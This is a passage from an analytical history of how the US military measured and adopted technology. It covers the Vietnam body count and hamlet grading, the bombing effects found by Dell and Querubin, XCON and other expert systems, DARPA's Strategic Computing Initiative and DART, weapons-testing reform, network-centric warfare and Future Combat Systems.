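Askonas defends MACV's headquarters, though not the field commanders. He points out that headquarters collected more than 180 metrics and that Westmoreland knew the weaknesses of the body count. Based on what is now known of North Vietnamese losses, he thinks the American totals were off by no more than 15 to 20%. He argues that most of the overcounting came from small infantry patrols, while the largest share of the counted dead came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more cautious.

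*The War in Numbers* also casts doubt on the idea that the totals were too high, but for a different reason. Troops could seldom inspect the places that artillery and aircraft had hit, communist units often carried off their dead, and many soldiers must have died of disease. These uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. The United States claimed that hostile action killed 851,000 communist soldiers from 1965 to 1972. Vietnam's government has since reported 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war. The Vietnamese figures look like rough estimates and cover more years, so they aren't conclusive, but they don't suggest that the American count was grossly exaggerated.

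The two accounts disagree about how well anyone could assess artillery fire, and Kinnard's experience supports the more skeptical one. When he took over an artillery command in 1969, he asked how his staff chose their intelligence targets. A lieutenant showed Kinnard that he picked points at random on a map, within the areas where night firing was allowed, so nobody could have known much about the results.

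Even an accurate total would not have made the body count a good guide for commanders, who had to decide month by month where to send troops. Errors that cancel out over eight years may not cancel out in one province in one month. The other metrics did not make up for this weakness. According to Askonas, MACV's computers produced a mass of data that nobody could interpret, because the command had no strategy clear enough to show which figures mattered most.

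MACV's estimates of enemy strength, which the crossover calculation also required, were further off. From May 1966 to October 1967 it reported the same number of irregulars (guerrillas and part-time militia), 112,760. In May 1967 its intelligence chief was ready to raise the figure for guerrillas and militia by more than half and to double the figure for political staff. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change. That summer, the lowest estimates that analysts could justify implied a total well above 400,000, while the official figure was 297,000. MACV then dropped the militia and political staff from the total, which fell to 235,852 in October.

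The command's preference for low numbers soon affected its estimates of regular troops. On January 31, 1968, as the communists began the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it had raised its January figure to 93,501. If MACV had acknowledged the buildup earlier, officials might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously. Career incentives favored low numbers, and so did a legitimacy incentive, because the command wanted figures that would look like progress to outsiders.

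The Air Force had a similar problem counting the trucks it destroyed. American aircraft dropped about 2.1 million tons of munitions on Laos, mostly along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. Under Igloo White, a program that began in 1967, aircraft scattered sound and vibration sensors along the trail. Staff at a computer center in Thailand used the signals to estimate where a convoy was heading and directed aircraft to it. The sensors could detect a truck but not confirm that a bomb had destroyed it, and the Air Force relied heavily on what aircrews reported seeing, often at night. In 1971 Senate staff reported that the Air Force had claimed to destroy more trucks in a year than American officials believed existed in all of North Vietnam.

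American commanders later disowned the body count. General Tommy Franks, who led the invasion of Afghanistan, said, "We don't do body counts." But according to The New Republic's *The Vietnamization of Afghanistan*, the military kept a secret tally of insurgents killed in Iraq, which it released in 2007 after a Freedom of Information Act request. It also began publishing the number of enemy dead from some large operations in Afghanistan.

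### Grading the hamlets

In January 1967, at McNamara's request, American officials in Saigon started the Hamlet Evaluation System to track the South Vietnamese government's control of the countryside, which body counts did not measure. Each month, the American adviser in each district graded all its hamlets, the small settlements that made up a village, on 35 military, political, economic and social topics. Province advisers reviewed the grades and sent them to Saigon, where staff entered them into a computer.

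An A rating meant that the government had nearly eliminated the Viet Cong from a hamlet and provided good services there. B and C meant reasonably secure government control. D meant that the Viet Cong had a significant presence at night, and E meant that they dominated at night. Hamlets they controlled outright had a separate category, VC.

By these ratings, the share of hamlets graded A, B or C rose from 40% in January 1967 to 45% a year later. It fell back to 40% in May 1968, after the Tet Offensive, and then rose to 60% in January 1969 and 81% in January 1970. The 1968 fall shows that the system could record bad news, which a purely promotional measure would not have done.

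The later gains are harder to interpret. Fewer than 4% of hamlets had an A in January 1970, and the government's policy of "fast-and-thin" pacification favored superficial control of many hamlets over firmer control of a few. That policy was the quickest way to raise the number of hamlets graded C or better, whether or not the grades influenced it.

*The War in Numbers* describes two upward biases in the hamlet grades. American and Vietnamese officers whose careers depended on progress often influenced the grades. The South Vietnamese government also might not recognize a settlement as a hamlet if the Viet Cong ran it completely, which would leave it out of the count. Even so, the hamlet grades were probably more realistic than the body count or the estimates of enemy strength.

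### The 1968 test of the ratings

In 1967 the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation to check the Hamlet Evaluation System. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) tested the system's reliability (whether different observers agreed) but not its validity (whether the grades were true), because nobody had an independent measure of how far the government had pacified a hamlet.

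Their analysts interviewed advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of those districts, Vietnamese students questioned 543 residents and 66 local officials from 106 hamlets, without revealing any link to the analysts. The analysts turned the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' grades for the same hamlets. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

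| Source compared with the adviser | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Advisers and residents agreed moderately on security. The correlation between their grades was 0.53, so one set accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other. The advisers' overall grades, however, had almost no relationship to what residents reported. The two ratings were within one letter grade of each other in 68.9% of hamlets, compared with 66.8% expected by chance.

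The low correlations partly reflect limits of the study rather than errors by the advisers. Residents' answers covered only 16 of the 35 topics, and all the grades used for comparison contained errors. The interviewers also could not safely enter any hamlets rated E or VC, which made up 40% of all rated hamlets in January 1967. Leaving out the worst hamlets narrows the range of grades, which tends to lower a correlation. It also left the study with no evidence about the places where the government was weakest.

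Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" from the national level down to the district, and a reasonably reliable guide to security trends. The district averages partly support this conclusion. In 20 of the 28 districts, the adviser's average was within a letter grade of the analysts', but in seven of the other eight the adviser was more optimistic.

Pool and colleagues nevertheless reported that advisers were not inflating their grades. They relied partly on the advisers' own accounts, in which only one of the 40 admitted that his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. They also found that superiors were not yet using the grades to evaluate officers, but warned that if headquarters stressed the system more, officers might take it as a call to show progress.

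Advisers with language training agreed with the analysts in 14 of 16 districts, and those without it in six of 12. The grades agreed in all nine districts where a civilian adviser was present and in 11 of the other 19. These samples are small, but they suggest that better-prepared raters would have improved the system.

Researchers found that only one of the four regional commands made much use of the hamlet ratings to manage operations. Officers typically read the report and used it mainly to prepare briefings. This is what one would expect if a legitimacy incentive was keeping the system going, since briefings require figures whether or not anyone acts on them.

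### From an adviser's judgment to a computed score

After two studies in 1968 found that advisers' grades for hamlets did not always match conditions there, the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective grading system. Advisers and their staff collected answers to 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy, and a computer calculated each hamlet's grade from the answers. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the method from records at Fort McNair in Washington.

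The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it began by treating the five hamlet classes, A to E, as equally likely, then updated these probabilities using Bayes's rule. For each answer, it multiplied the probability of each class by the chance that a hamlet of that class would produce the answer, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose an adviser reports that a hamlet has had no attacks but that there are guerrillas nearby. The chance of the first report is 90% for an A hamlet, 70% for a B, 50% for a C, 30% for a D and 10% for an E. The chance of the second is 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% for the same classes.

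| Class | Points | At the start | After "no attacks" | After "guerrillas nearby" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 36% | 22.5% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 28% | 26.3% |
| C | 3 | 20% | 20% | 25.0% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 12% | 18.8% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 4% | 7.5% |
| Average points | | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The group's score was the average, weighted by the probabilities. The computer rounded it to the nearest whole number, so this hamlet would score 4 (a B) after the first answer and 3 (a C) after the second. It then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall security score.

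The scores came from exact arithmetic on imprecise probabilities. The designers got the probabilities by asking field officers to estimate how likely each answer was for each class of hamlet. The estimates varied widely, and the designers discarded those furthest from the average and used the mean of the rest. Large changes in the score still corresponded to real changes in security, but the line between two grades was largely arbitrary.

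### How rounding exposed the effects of bombing

The overall score ran from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). According to Dell and Querubin's summary for VoxEU, the computer did not save the unrounded scores, and Air Force planners saw only whole numbers. In simplified terms, a hamlet with 1.49 became a 1, and a nearly identical hamlet with 1.51 became a 2. The computer actually rounded the scores in each of the 19 groups before combining them. If two groups scored 4.7 and 4.49, they rounded to 5 and 4 and combined into a 4, but if the second score had been 4.50, the result would have been a 5.

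Planners used the score, along with other factors such as enemy movements, to allocate bombing raids scheduled in advance. Because planners normally bomb places where the insurgency is already growing, a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets cannot separate the effects of bombs from the reasons for dropping them. But hamlets just on either side of a rounding threshold differed mainly in the grade the planners saw, which gave Dell and Querubin something close to an experiment.

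The original data survived because lawyers in a case against IBM had subpoenaed the tapes. Dell and Querubin used them to recalculate the unrounded scores and found that when a hamlet fell just below a rounding cutoff, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near a populated area rose by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, against an average of 28%. Hamlets on either side of the cutoff had been similar beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to planners, the cutoff made no difference to bombing. The score also had no detectable immediate effect on where ground troops operated.

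Dell and Querubin then estimated the effects of the extra bombing over the rest of the American war. Compared with no strikes, an average level of bombing raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, against a sample average of 38%. It raised the probability that the Viet Cong's political organization was active by 25 points and the probability of a Viet Cong attack by 9 points. The bombing also weakened the government it was supposed to protect. The probability that local officials collected taxes fell by 25 points, and access to primary school fell by 16 points.

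The damage fed back into the scores. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely.

These estimates are imprecise. The standard error for the effect on guerrilla squads implies a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 49 points, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The result also applies only to places that planners bombed because of a low score. Bombing may have had different effects in places they would have bombed anyway because they had detailed intelligence about valuable targets. Much of the outcome data came from the same advisers' reports, although opinion surveys and military records showed similar patterns.

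The scoring system showed planners roughly which hamlets were insecure. The harm may have come mostly from the rule that an insecure hamlet was a good place to bomb, and a more accurate score would not have corrected that rule.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets near the boundary between the US Marine and US Army zones. The Army favored metrics such as enemy dead and ammunition used. The Marines stationed small units in villages, worked with local police, and preferred to measure their work protecting and assisting villagers. Hamlets just inside the Marine zone suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their residents had more favorable views of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Conditions before the war escalated were fairly similar on both sides of the boundary. But the two services also differed in training, tactics and outlook, so the comparison cannot show how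 much of the difference in outcomes came from the body count.

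## Expert systems and the Pentagon's first AI program, 1983–1993

The designers of the computerized hamlet scores asked field officers for their judgment and turned the answers into probabilities. In the 1980s, companies and the Pentagon did something similar on a larger scale with expert systems, programs that apply the rules a specialist uses. A programmer interviews the specialist and writes the rules as if-then statements. A separate part of the program works out which rules fit each case.

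The best-known example was R1, later renamed XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose their own components, so nearly every computer it sold was different. Staff called technical editors checked that the parts of each order would work together and drew diagrams for the people who assembled them. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes the rules he drew from DEC's specialists. In simplified form, some of them make this chain:

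1. If the next part to install is a multiplexer, which connects several terminals to the computer, check its cabinet for free panel space.
2. If the cabinet has too little panel space, look for another cabinet on the order.
3. If the order includes no other cabinet, add one.

If a customer ordered a multiplexer and only one cabinet, which was already crowded, the program would add a second cabinet, even though no rule mentioned that particular order. When several rules applied, it generally chose the one with the most specific conditions.

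### How DEC tested XCON

DEC had tried and failed several times to automate the task with ordinary programs. Before relying on XCON, it tested the program in October and November 1979 by having six experts check its work on the 50 most recent orders, as McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years*. They found 12 mistakes, so XCON handled at least 38 orders (76%) correctly. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that the technical editors did not usually work out. Nobody counted the editors' own mistakes on the same orders, so the trial could not prove that XCON was better than they were, though the experts thought it probably was.

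When XCON went to work in January 1980, the editor who had previously configured these machines checked its diagrams before technicians used them. Between May and December, supervisors filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Errors in XCON's rules and component descriptions caused roughly three-fifths of these reports. Most of the others came from mistakes in the data staff entered or from supervisors misreading a correct diagram. XCON was therefore probably wrong on about a quarter of orders, much as in the trial. This disturbed many people at DEC, who had expected it to reach 90% accuracy quickly.

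A complaint in July 1980 was about XCON adding missing parts to orders, which it did correctly. About a fifth of orders lacked a necessary part, but the factories did not add parts without asking. They assembled what they could and contacted the customer about the rest, so a diagram of the completed order did not help them. Programmers changed XCON to produce a second diagram without the additions, which took less than a month of one person's work.

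XCON improved steadily under this scrutiny. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university notes, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. The estimate presumably came from DEC, which also sold computers to AI developers and profited from XCON's fame. Still, DEC had good reason to find XCON's errors, since it paid for them.

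### Why other firms followed

*R1 And Beyond*, an account by the DEC engineer Polit, dates the rush into expert systems to about 1982, when American corporations began to take an interest in them. Newspapers and magazines were covering AI widely, and Japan had made it the focus of its Fifth Generation project, a government-backed effort to build a new kind of computer. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which corporations could judge the technology.

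XCON was also an unusually favorable example. McDermott had nearly started with an older line of DEC computers, which had more than ten times as many components as the line he chose and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought that if he had started there, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON.

Consultants added to the pressure. Butler Cox Foundation (1983), a research service for corporate members, called expert systems primitive and predicted that they would not revolutionize data processing within five years. Butler Cox Foundation (1987) told members that they had a "limited window of opportunity" to gain a competitive advantage. The evidence had improved by then, since many businesses were using the systems, but the consultants were also appealing to members' fear of being left behind. Around 1990 Expert Systems Strategies, a trade newsletter, reported that buyers had grown steadily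 more confident, although most of the buyers' own data-processing staff were still skeptical.

### What happened to the early systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to learn what had become of commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalog. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive. Gill attributed the short lives of many systems to users who did not accept them, developers who left, trouble in moving from development to maintenance, and changes in company priorities, rather than to missed technical or economic targets. The industry's market was about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted.

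The estimate that a third of expert systems lasted may be too high, because a catalog of commercial applications probably left out many projects that had already failed. On the other hand, a company can drop a system that has served it well. In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) describe eight systems they helped build at Nokia. One configured several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges during the 1990s, and Nokia stopped using it only when that business declined.

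The organizational and technical causes that Gill separates also overlap. Nokia engineers found it fairly easy to collect design rules for radio circuits in a prototype but very hard to keep them up to date. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to 2,500 four years later, and DEC's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. DEC then set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train maintainers. A firm that lost its only trained developer had a staffing problem, but expert systems were so hard to maintain that such losses were unusually damaging.

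Success also depended on the kind of task. O'Keefe and Preece, in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, found that the successful systems did well-defined work. For instance, a bank's program could decide routine loan applications and pass the difficult ones to a specialist. Programs meant to guide executives through general business decisions did badly, partly because users wanted to control how they reached a decision and looked for ways around the program.

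### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for the programming languages in which McDermott wrote XCON. In 1983 it began the much larger Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. Funding rose from $50 million in fiscal year 1984 to $95 million in 1985. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs, describes the plan as a pyramid, with microelectronics at the bottom and AI at the top. DARPA expected progress at each level to make the next possible, and it expected large gains in speed from connecting many processors in parallel.

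DARPA's leaders disagreed about where to begin. Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, wanted to build the basic technology first and expected useful applications to follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted to start with specific military applications and develop the technology they required. *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program* (2019) explains that a program this large had to be sold to the congressional committees that oversaw DARPA's budget. A self-driving vehicle was easier to explain to them than a new processor design.

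Cooper's approach shaped the public plan, which scheduled demonstrations for three applications. The Autonomous Land Vehicle was to drive itself, the Pilot's Associate was to advise a fighter pilot in flight, and a battle-management system was to help a naval commander plan operations. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that DARPA chose them partly because they would intrigue the armed services. The planners then worked backward from the applications to technical targets. Computers were to understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit.

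The program produced some working systems but fell well short of its plan. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a test road at about 20 kilometers an hour but could cross rough ground at only about 3, and DARPA soon dropped the project. The Pilot's Associate ran in a simulator but never became standard equipment in fighters. The Pacific Fleet's headquarters did receive an expert system that helped staff reassign ships when one became unavailable. By 1988 researchers at Carnegie Mellon had built a program that recognized continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

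The initiative was overoptimistic, but most of it was not early adoption as defined here, because DARPA was paying for research and prototypes. Abandoning a test vehicle cost far less than abandoning a finished system like SAGE would have. Fear of Japan explains the size of the budget better than it explains any decision to field a system. Japan also proved a weaker rival than Americans had feared, since its project ended in the early 1990s without producing a commercially successful computer.

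### Why DART succeeded

DARPA also paid for the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which planners used during the 1991 Gulf War to help revise the schedule for moving forces overseas. The schedule listed which units and supplies had to travel, from where and by what date. DART also helped planners check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry it out.

In an invented example, a plan calls for 12,000 tons of cargo to arrive by air within ten days. The planners have 30 aircraft, each of which carries 50 tons and takes three days for a round trip. That allows ten deliveries a day, or 500 tons, so only about 5,000 tons will arrive on time. The planners must find more aircraft, send some cargo by sea or accept a delay. A real plan contains thousands of such items competing for the same aircraft and ports, so changing one can disrupt the others.

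DART's task suited a computer. The cargo, distances and capacities were known well enough to calculate, and planners could check a suspicious result. They already did the same work more slowly, so they knew what they wanted from the tool. They also kept control of the decision, so DART did not have to judge whether a military plan was wise. The Autonomous Land Vehicle, by contrast, had to interpret camera images, and the Pilot's Associate had to work out what a pilot needed during combat.

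The project also moved forward because the military needed it. The encyclopedia article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool* recounts that a November 1989 exercise had revealed bottlenecks in the military's support systems. The developers showed officers an early version in July 1990. After a formal proposal that November, they produced a working prototype in eight weeks and delivered it to US Transportation Command as the fighting began. Work continued after the war, and Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992) documented the finished version for DARPA in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*.

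The Department of Commerce later reported that DART had repaid everything the US government had spent on AI research over 30 years. That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the prototype arrived too late to plan the first months of the Gulf buildup, which began in August 1990, and any estimate of savings depends on a guess about how planners would have managed without DART.

Large savings are still plausible because even small improvements to a huge transport operation can save a lot of money. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes a separate scheduling tool, which the Air Force's airlift command and Oak Ridge National Laboratory put into use within three months. A typical mission cost $280,000, and the command had flown more than 25,000 by August 1991, for a total of roughly $7 billion. A schedule that needed 1% fewer missions would have saved about $70 million.

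### An independent office for testing

Congress was meanwhile losing patience with how the Pentagon tested weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard had adopted a "fly before you buy" rule in 1971, but the services did not follow it consistently. GAO told Congress in its June 1983 report, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, that the Department was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform. Testers lacked aerial targets and simulators of enemy electronic warfare, and GAO worried that pressures on the programs kept decision makers from giving test results enough weight.

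Support for reforming weapons testing crossed political lines. Asman's *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, called reform long overdue. Later that year, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, by POGO, a watchdog group that investigates government waste, describes its aim as protecting tests from the officials who buy the weapons.

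Under the U.S. Code, the President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent and must tell both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. Since 1994 the Director has been able to give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval. A Director who sends Congress a classified report must also supply an unclassified version.

These powers protect information. The Director can refuse to approve an inadequate plan for testing a major weapon. A report must come before full production, but the Secretary can read that the weapon failed and buy it anyway. The services can also order early batches before the test takes place. The office depends on the Secretary for its staff, which the Pentagon cut sharply in 2025.

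### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York air-defense gun was the new system's first prominent test. The Army wanted an armored vehicle that could protect its tanks from aircraft and helicopters, as Soviet gun vehicles already did for theirs. To save time, Ford Aerospace built it from existing parts, including a tank chassis, 40-millimeter guns and a radar derived from the F-16 fighter's. A computer used the radar data to identify targets and rank them for the crew.

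The parts had worked elsewhere, but the combination was new. A radar designed to find aircraft from the air now had to pick out helicopters hovering near trees and hills. The Army ordered production guns in 1982, three years before the decisive operational tests. Those tests showed that the guns improved too little on the weapons the Army already had. By then, newer Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from beyond the guns' range.

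Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger canceled the program in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. Realistic testing kept the Army from equipping its divisions with a weapon that would not have protected them, but running the tests before ordering the guns would have saved far more money.

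## Network-centric warfare and the Army's Future Combat Systems, 1998–2009

The Sergeant York gun failed although its main parts had worked elsewhere. In the late 1990s American officers took up network-centric warfare, an idea that depended on connecting thousands of parts, from satellites to soldiers' radios. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the Pentagon's Joint Staff, set it out in January 1998 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. They wanted the armed forces to plan around the network that links ships, tanks and aircraft instead of around each machine. According to World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, the concept came to dominate American military thinking and influenced what the services bought.

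### From linked sensors to faster decisions

The argument runs in five steps.

1. Radars, drones and soldiers send what they detect to a common network, not just to the ship or unit that owns the sensor.
2. The network combines these reports into one picture, which every commander and unit can see.
3. With a shared picture, a unit can fire at a target that another unit found, and neighboring units can coordinate without waiting for orders.
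4. Commanders therefore act sooner. *Speed of command*, as *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* defines it, is the conversion of better information into action.
5. A force that keeps acting first removes the enemy's options one after another. Cebrowski and Garstka called the result "lock-out", a business term for a market that rivals can no longer enter.

In a hypothetical example, an enemy missile launcher fires and drives away 15 minutes later. A drone operator sees it and tells a battalion, which tells a division, which tells an air base. If each call takes five minutes and the aircraft needs another five to get there, it arrives five minutes after the launcher has left. If the nearest pilot sees the drone's report at once, the aircraft arrives ten minutes before the launcher leaves.

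Engineers can test the first two steps. The last two also depend on commanders deciding well at speed and on the enemy failing to find a counter. Cebrowski and Garstka relied heavily on evidence from business and computing to support those two steps.

### The Wal-Mart analogy

Wal-Mart's checkout scanners recorded what each store sold, and the company shared the data with suppliers, who could restock the shelves without waiting for an order. Pentagon officials had noticed this system by 1997, when Munro's *Just-in-Time Warfare* reported a senior official's view that similar networks could make forces more efficient in combat and weapons cheaper. In the same article, defense and industry officials warned that the technology would require difficult changes in organization and culture.

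The comparison with retail works better for supplying an army, which resembles supplying stores, than for fighting with one. A wrong sales forecast soon shows up as an empty shelf, and shoppers have no reason to hide what they buy. Enemies do hide, and they change their behavior once they learn what the sensors can detect.

The Marine colonel T. X. Hammes made this objection within months, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He pointed to Mogadishu in 1993, where Somali fighters mixed with civilians and brought in large numbers of rocket-propelled grenades without American commanders knowing. He argued that an opponent could also avoid the kind of fight the Americans had chosen, as Saddam Hussein did in early 1998 when he dispersed his forces and negotiated. He added that an enemy needed to defeat only one part of the system, such as the sensors, to defeat all of it.

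Alberts, Garstka and Stein (1999), in *Network Centric Warfare*, conceded much of this. They called the idea that what is good for business is good for the Pentagon "a dangerous oversimplification" and said they used business lessons as hypotheses. They also wanted rigorous tests that included attacks on the network. That is a sensible position, but the services were soon justifying large purchases with a hypothesis that still needed testing.

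### Metcalfe's law

Under Metcalfe's law, a network's value grows with the square of its number of members. A network of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the pairs.

Metcalfe's law counts every pair of members in a network as equally valuable, which is rarely true. A tank commander may need constant reports from the next platoon and none from a mechanic 50 miles away. In 2006, Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly proposed that a network of *n* members is instead worth about *n* log *n*. They assumed that a member's most useful contact is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, which adds up to roughly log *n* for each member.

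Radios in a network also lose capacity because they share the same airwaves and relay one another's messages. Gupta and Kumar showed in 2000 that when *n* randomly placed radios send messages to randomly chosen partners, each radio's capacity falls in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). The table applies these rules to the 30 radios the Army had tested for Future Combat Systems by 2009 and the 5,000 a brigade might need.

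| Quantity | 30 radios | 5,000 radios | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs (Metcalfe) | 435 | 12.5 million | 28,700 times as many |
| Value if contacts differ in usefulness (*n* log *n*) | 102 | 42,600 | 417 times as much |
| Capacity per radio, with 30 radios as 100% | 100% | 5% | 95% less |

The last row is a rough guide, because networks do better when most messages travel only a short way and worse when an enemy jams them. But each added radio leaves less capacity for the others, which is the opposite of what Metcalfe's law suggests to a planner. In 2004 GAO reported an internal study that put the Army's demand for bandwidth at ten times the supply, with drones' sensors the largest users.

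### Two tests before the Iraq war

The strongest evidence for network-centric warfare came from air combat. Link 16 is a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that other fighters and radar planes are tracking. Pilots without it have to work out where those aircraft are from their own radar and voice radio. In the mid-1990s the US Air Force flew F-15s with and without the link in more than 12,000 practice sorties, which Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND analyzed in 2005.

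| Opponents shot down per F-15 lost | Voice radio only | With Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Night | 3.6 | 9.4 |

By day, pilots lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 opponents they shot down without the link, and about 12 with it. The trials compared similar pilots in the same type of aircraft and measured whether they fought better, which a readiness rating does not. They are weaker evidence about ground war, because only a few pilots shared the picture, nearly every aircraft on it mattered to all of them, and radar detects an aircraft in the sky more easily than a man with a grenade launcher in a city.

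Millennium Challenge 2002 tested network-centric warfare against an opponent who looked for ways around it. Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed new concepts for all the services, spent about $250 million on the exercise, which combined live troops with simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the "Red" side, a fictional Persian Gulf state. He expected the American "Blue" side to listen to his radios, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When Blue's fleet approached, he attacked first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

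The organizers refloated the fleet and continued. They then restricted what Van Riper could do, for instance by ordering him to switch on air-defense radars so that Blue could destroy them. He gave up command of the Red force in protest and said the organizers had scripted the result.

The organizers restarted the exercise because thousands of live troops were available for only a few weeks. Defenders of the exercise also say that its rules had put the ships closer to shore than an admiral would have chosen. These points justify refloating the ships better than they justify the later restrictions, after which a Blue victory was weak evidence that the concepts worked.

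Van Riper and Small Wars Journal give different reasons why better sensors did not produce better decisions. Van Riper concluded that network-centric ideas were "fundamentally flawed" because they relied on systems analysis of decisions. Small Wars Journal instead blames Blue's staff, arguing that its leaders failed to treat the silence on Red's radios as information because they relied on technology without knowing how to analyze what it gave them.

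### Iraq in 2003

In the months before it invaded Iraq, the US Army fitted more than a thousand vehicles with Blue Force Tracker. Each set found its position by satellite navigation and reported it by satellite, and a screen showed friendly vehicles as blue symbols on a map. Commanders had previously asked for positions by radio and marked them by hand. The Army adopted the system early and fielded it in a hurry. Officers credited it with helping units keep track of one another in darkness and sandstorms.

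Their testimony is plausible, though nobody ran a comparison like the one for Link 16. The task also suited the technology, because friendly forces willingly reported their positions and crews could often check the screen by looking outside. But reports lagged by minutes, so the screen was a poor guide to whether it was safe to fire.

The network was much less useful for locating the enemy. On April 2, 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates southwest of Baghdad. The journalist David Talbot reported in *Technology Review* in 2004 that intelligence had warned Marcone of a single Iraqi brigade. Three brigades came, with 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers, and the battalion learned their strength by fighting them. It won using tanks whose armor could withstand hits.

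Patriot air-defense batteries, deployed to shoot down Iraqi missiles, also shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. On April 2 Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar because he thought an enemy radar was targeting him.

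The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, published its explanation in 2005. It judged the defense against missiles a substantial success but found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly. It also found that batteries had too little information from other radars. People assumed that air-defense systems routinely shared and matched their tracks, but the Board thought the military was a long way from that. Designers had built the Patriots for heavy missile attacks, so the systems worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

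In Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and the Iraqi air force flew none, while Iraqi missiles arrived in small numbers. Patriots therefore had millions of chances, by the Board's estimate, to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If there were two million, to take an invented figure, a system that erred once in a million would still shoot down two friendly aircraft. The Board recommended closer human control. But the Patriot crews had accepted wrong identifications, just as the crew of the Vincennes had rejected a correct one, and neither had much time to check.

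### Information in place of armor

Future Combat Systems began in May 2003, a few weeks after the fall of Baghdad. The Army had a real problem, because its heavy units took too long to deploy and its light units lacked firepower. In 1999 the Army had taken weeks to move a force built around 24 Apache helicopters to Albania for the war over Kosovo, and the helicopters never fought. That October General Eric Shinseki, the Army's Chief of Staff, set the goal of putting a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours.

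The rest of the design followed from that goal. To move quickly, the vehicles had to fit into the C-130, a common transport aircraft, which limited them to about 19 tons. An Abrams tank weighs more than three times as much. Vehicles that light could not carry heavy armor, so crews would have to rely on the network for protection instead, using it to find and kill the enemy before he could shoot.

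An example with invented numbers shows what this required. Suppose the enemy fires first in 80% of a tank's encounters and one in ten of those shots penetrates. The tank is lost in 8% of encounters. If half the shots penetrate a light vehicle, it is as safe as the tank only if the enemy fires first in no more than 16% of encounters. A roadside bomb always strikes first, so if bombs penetrate at the same rates as shots, the tank is lost in 10% of bomb attacks and the light vehicle in 50%.

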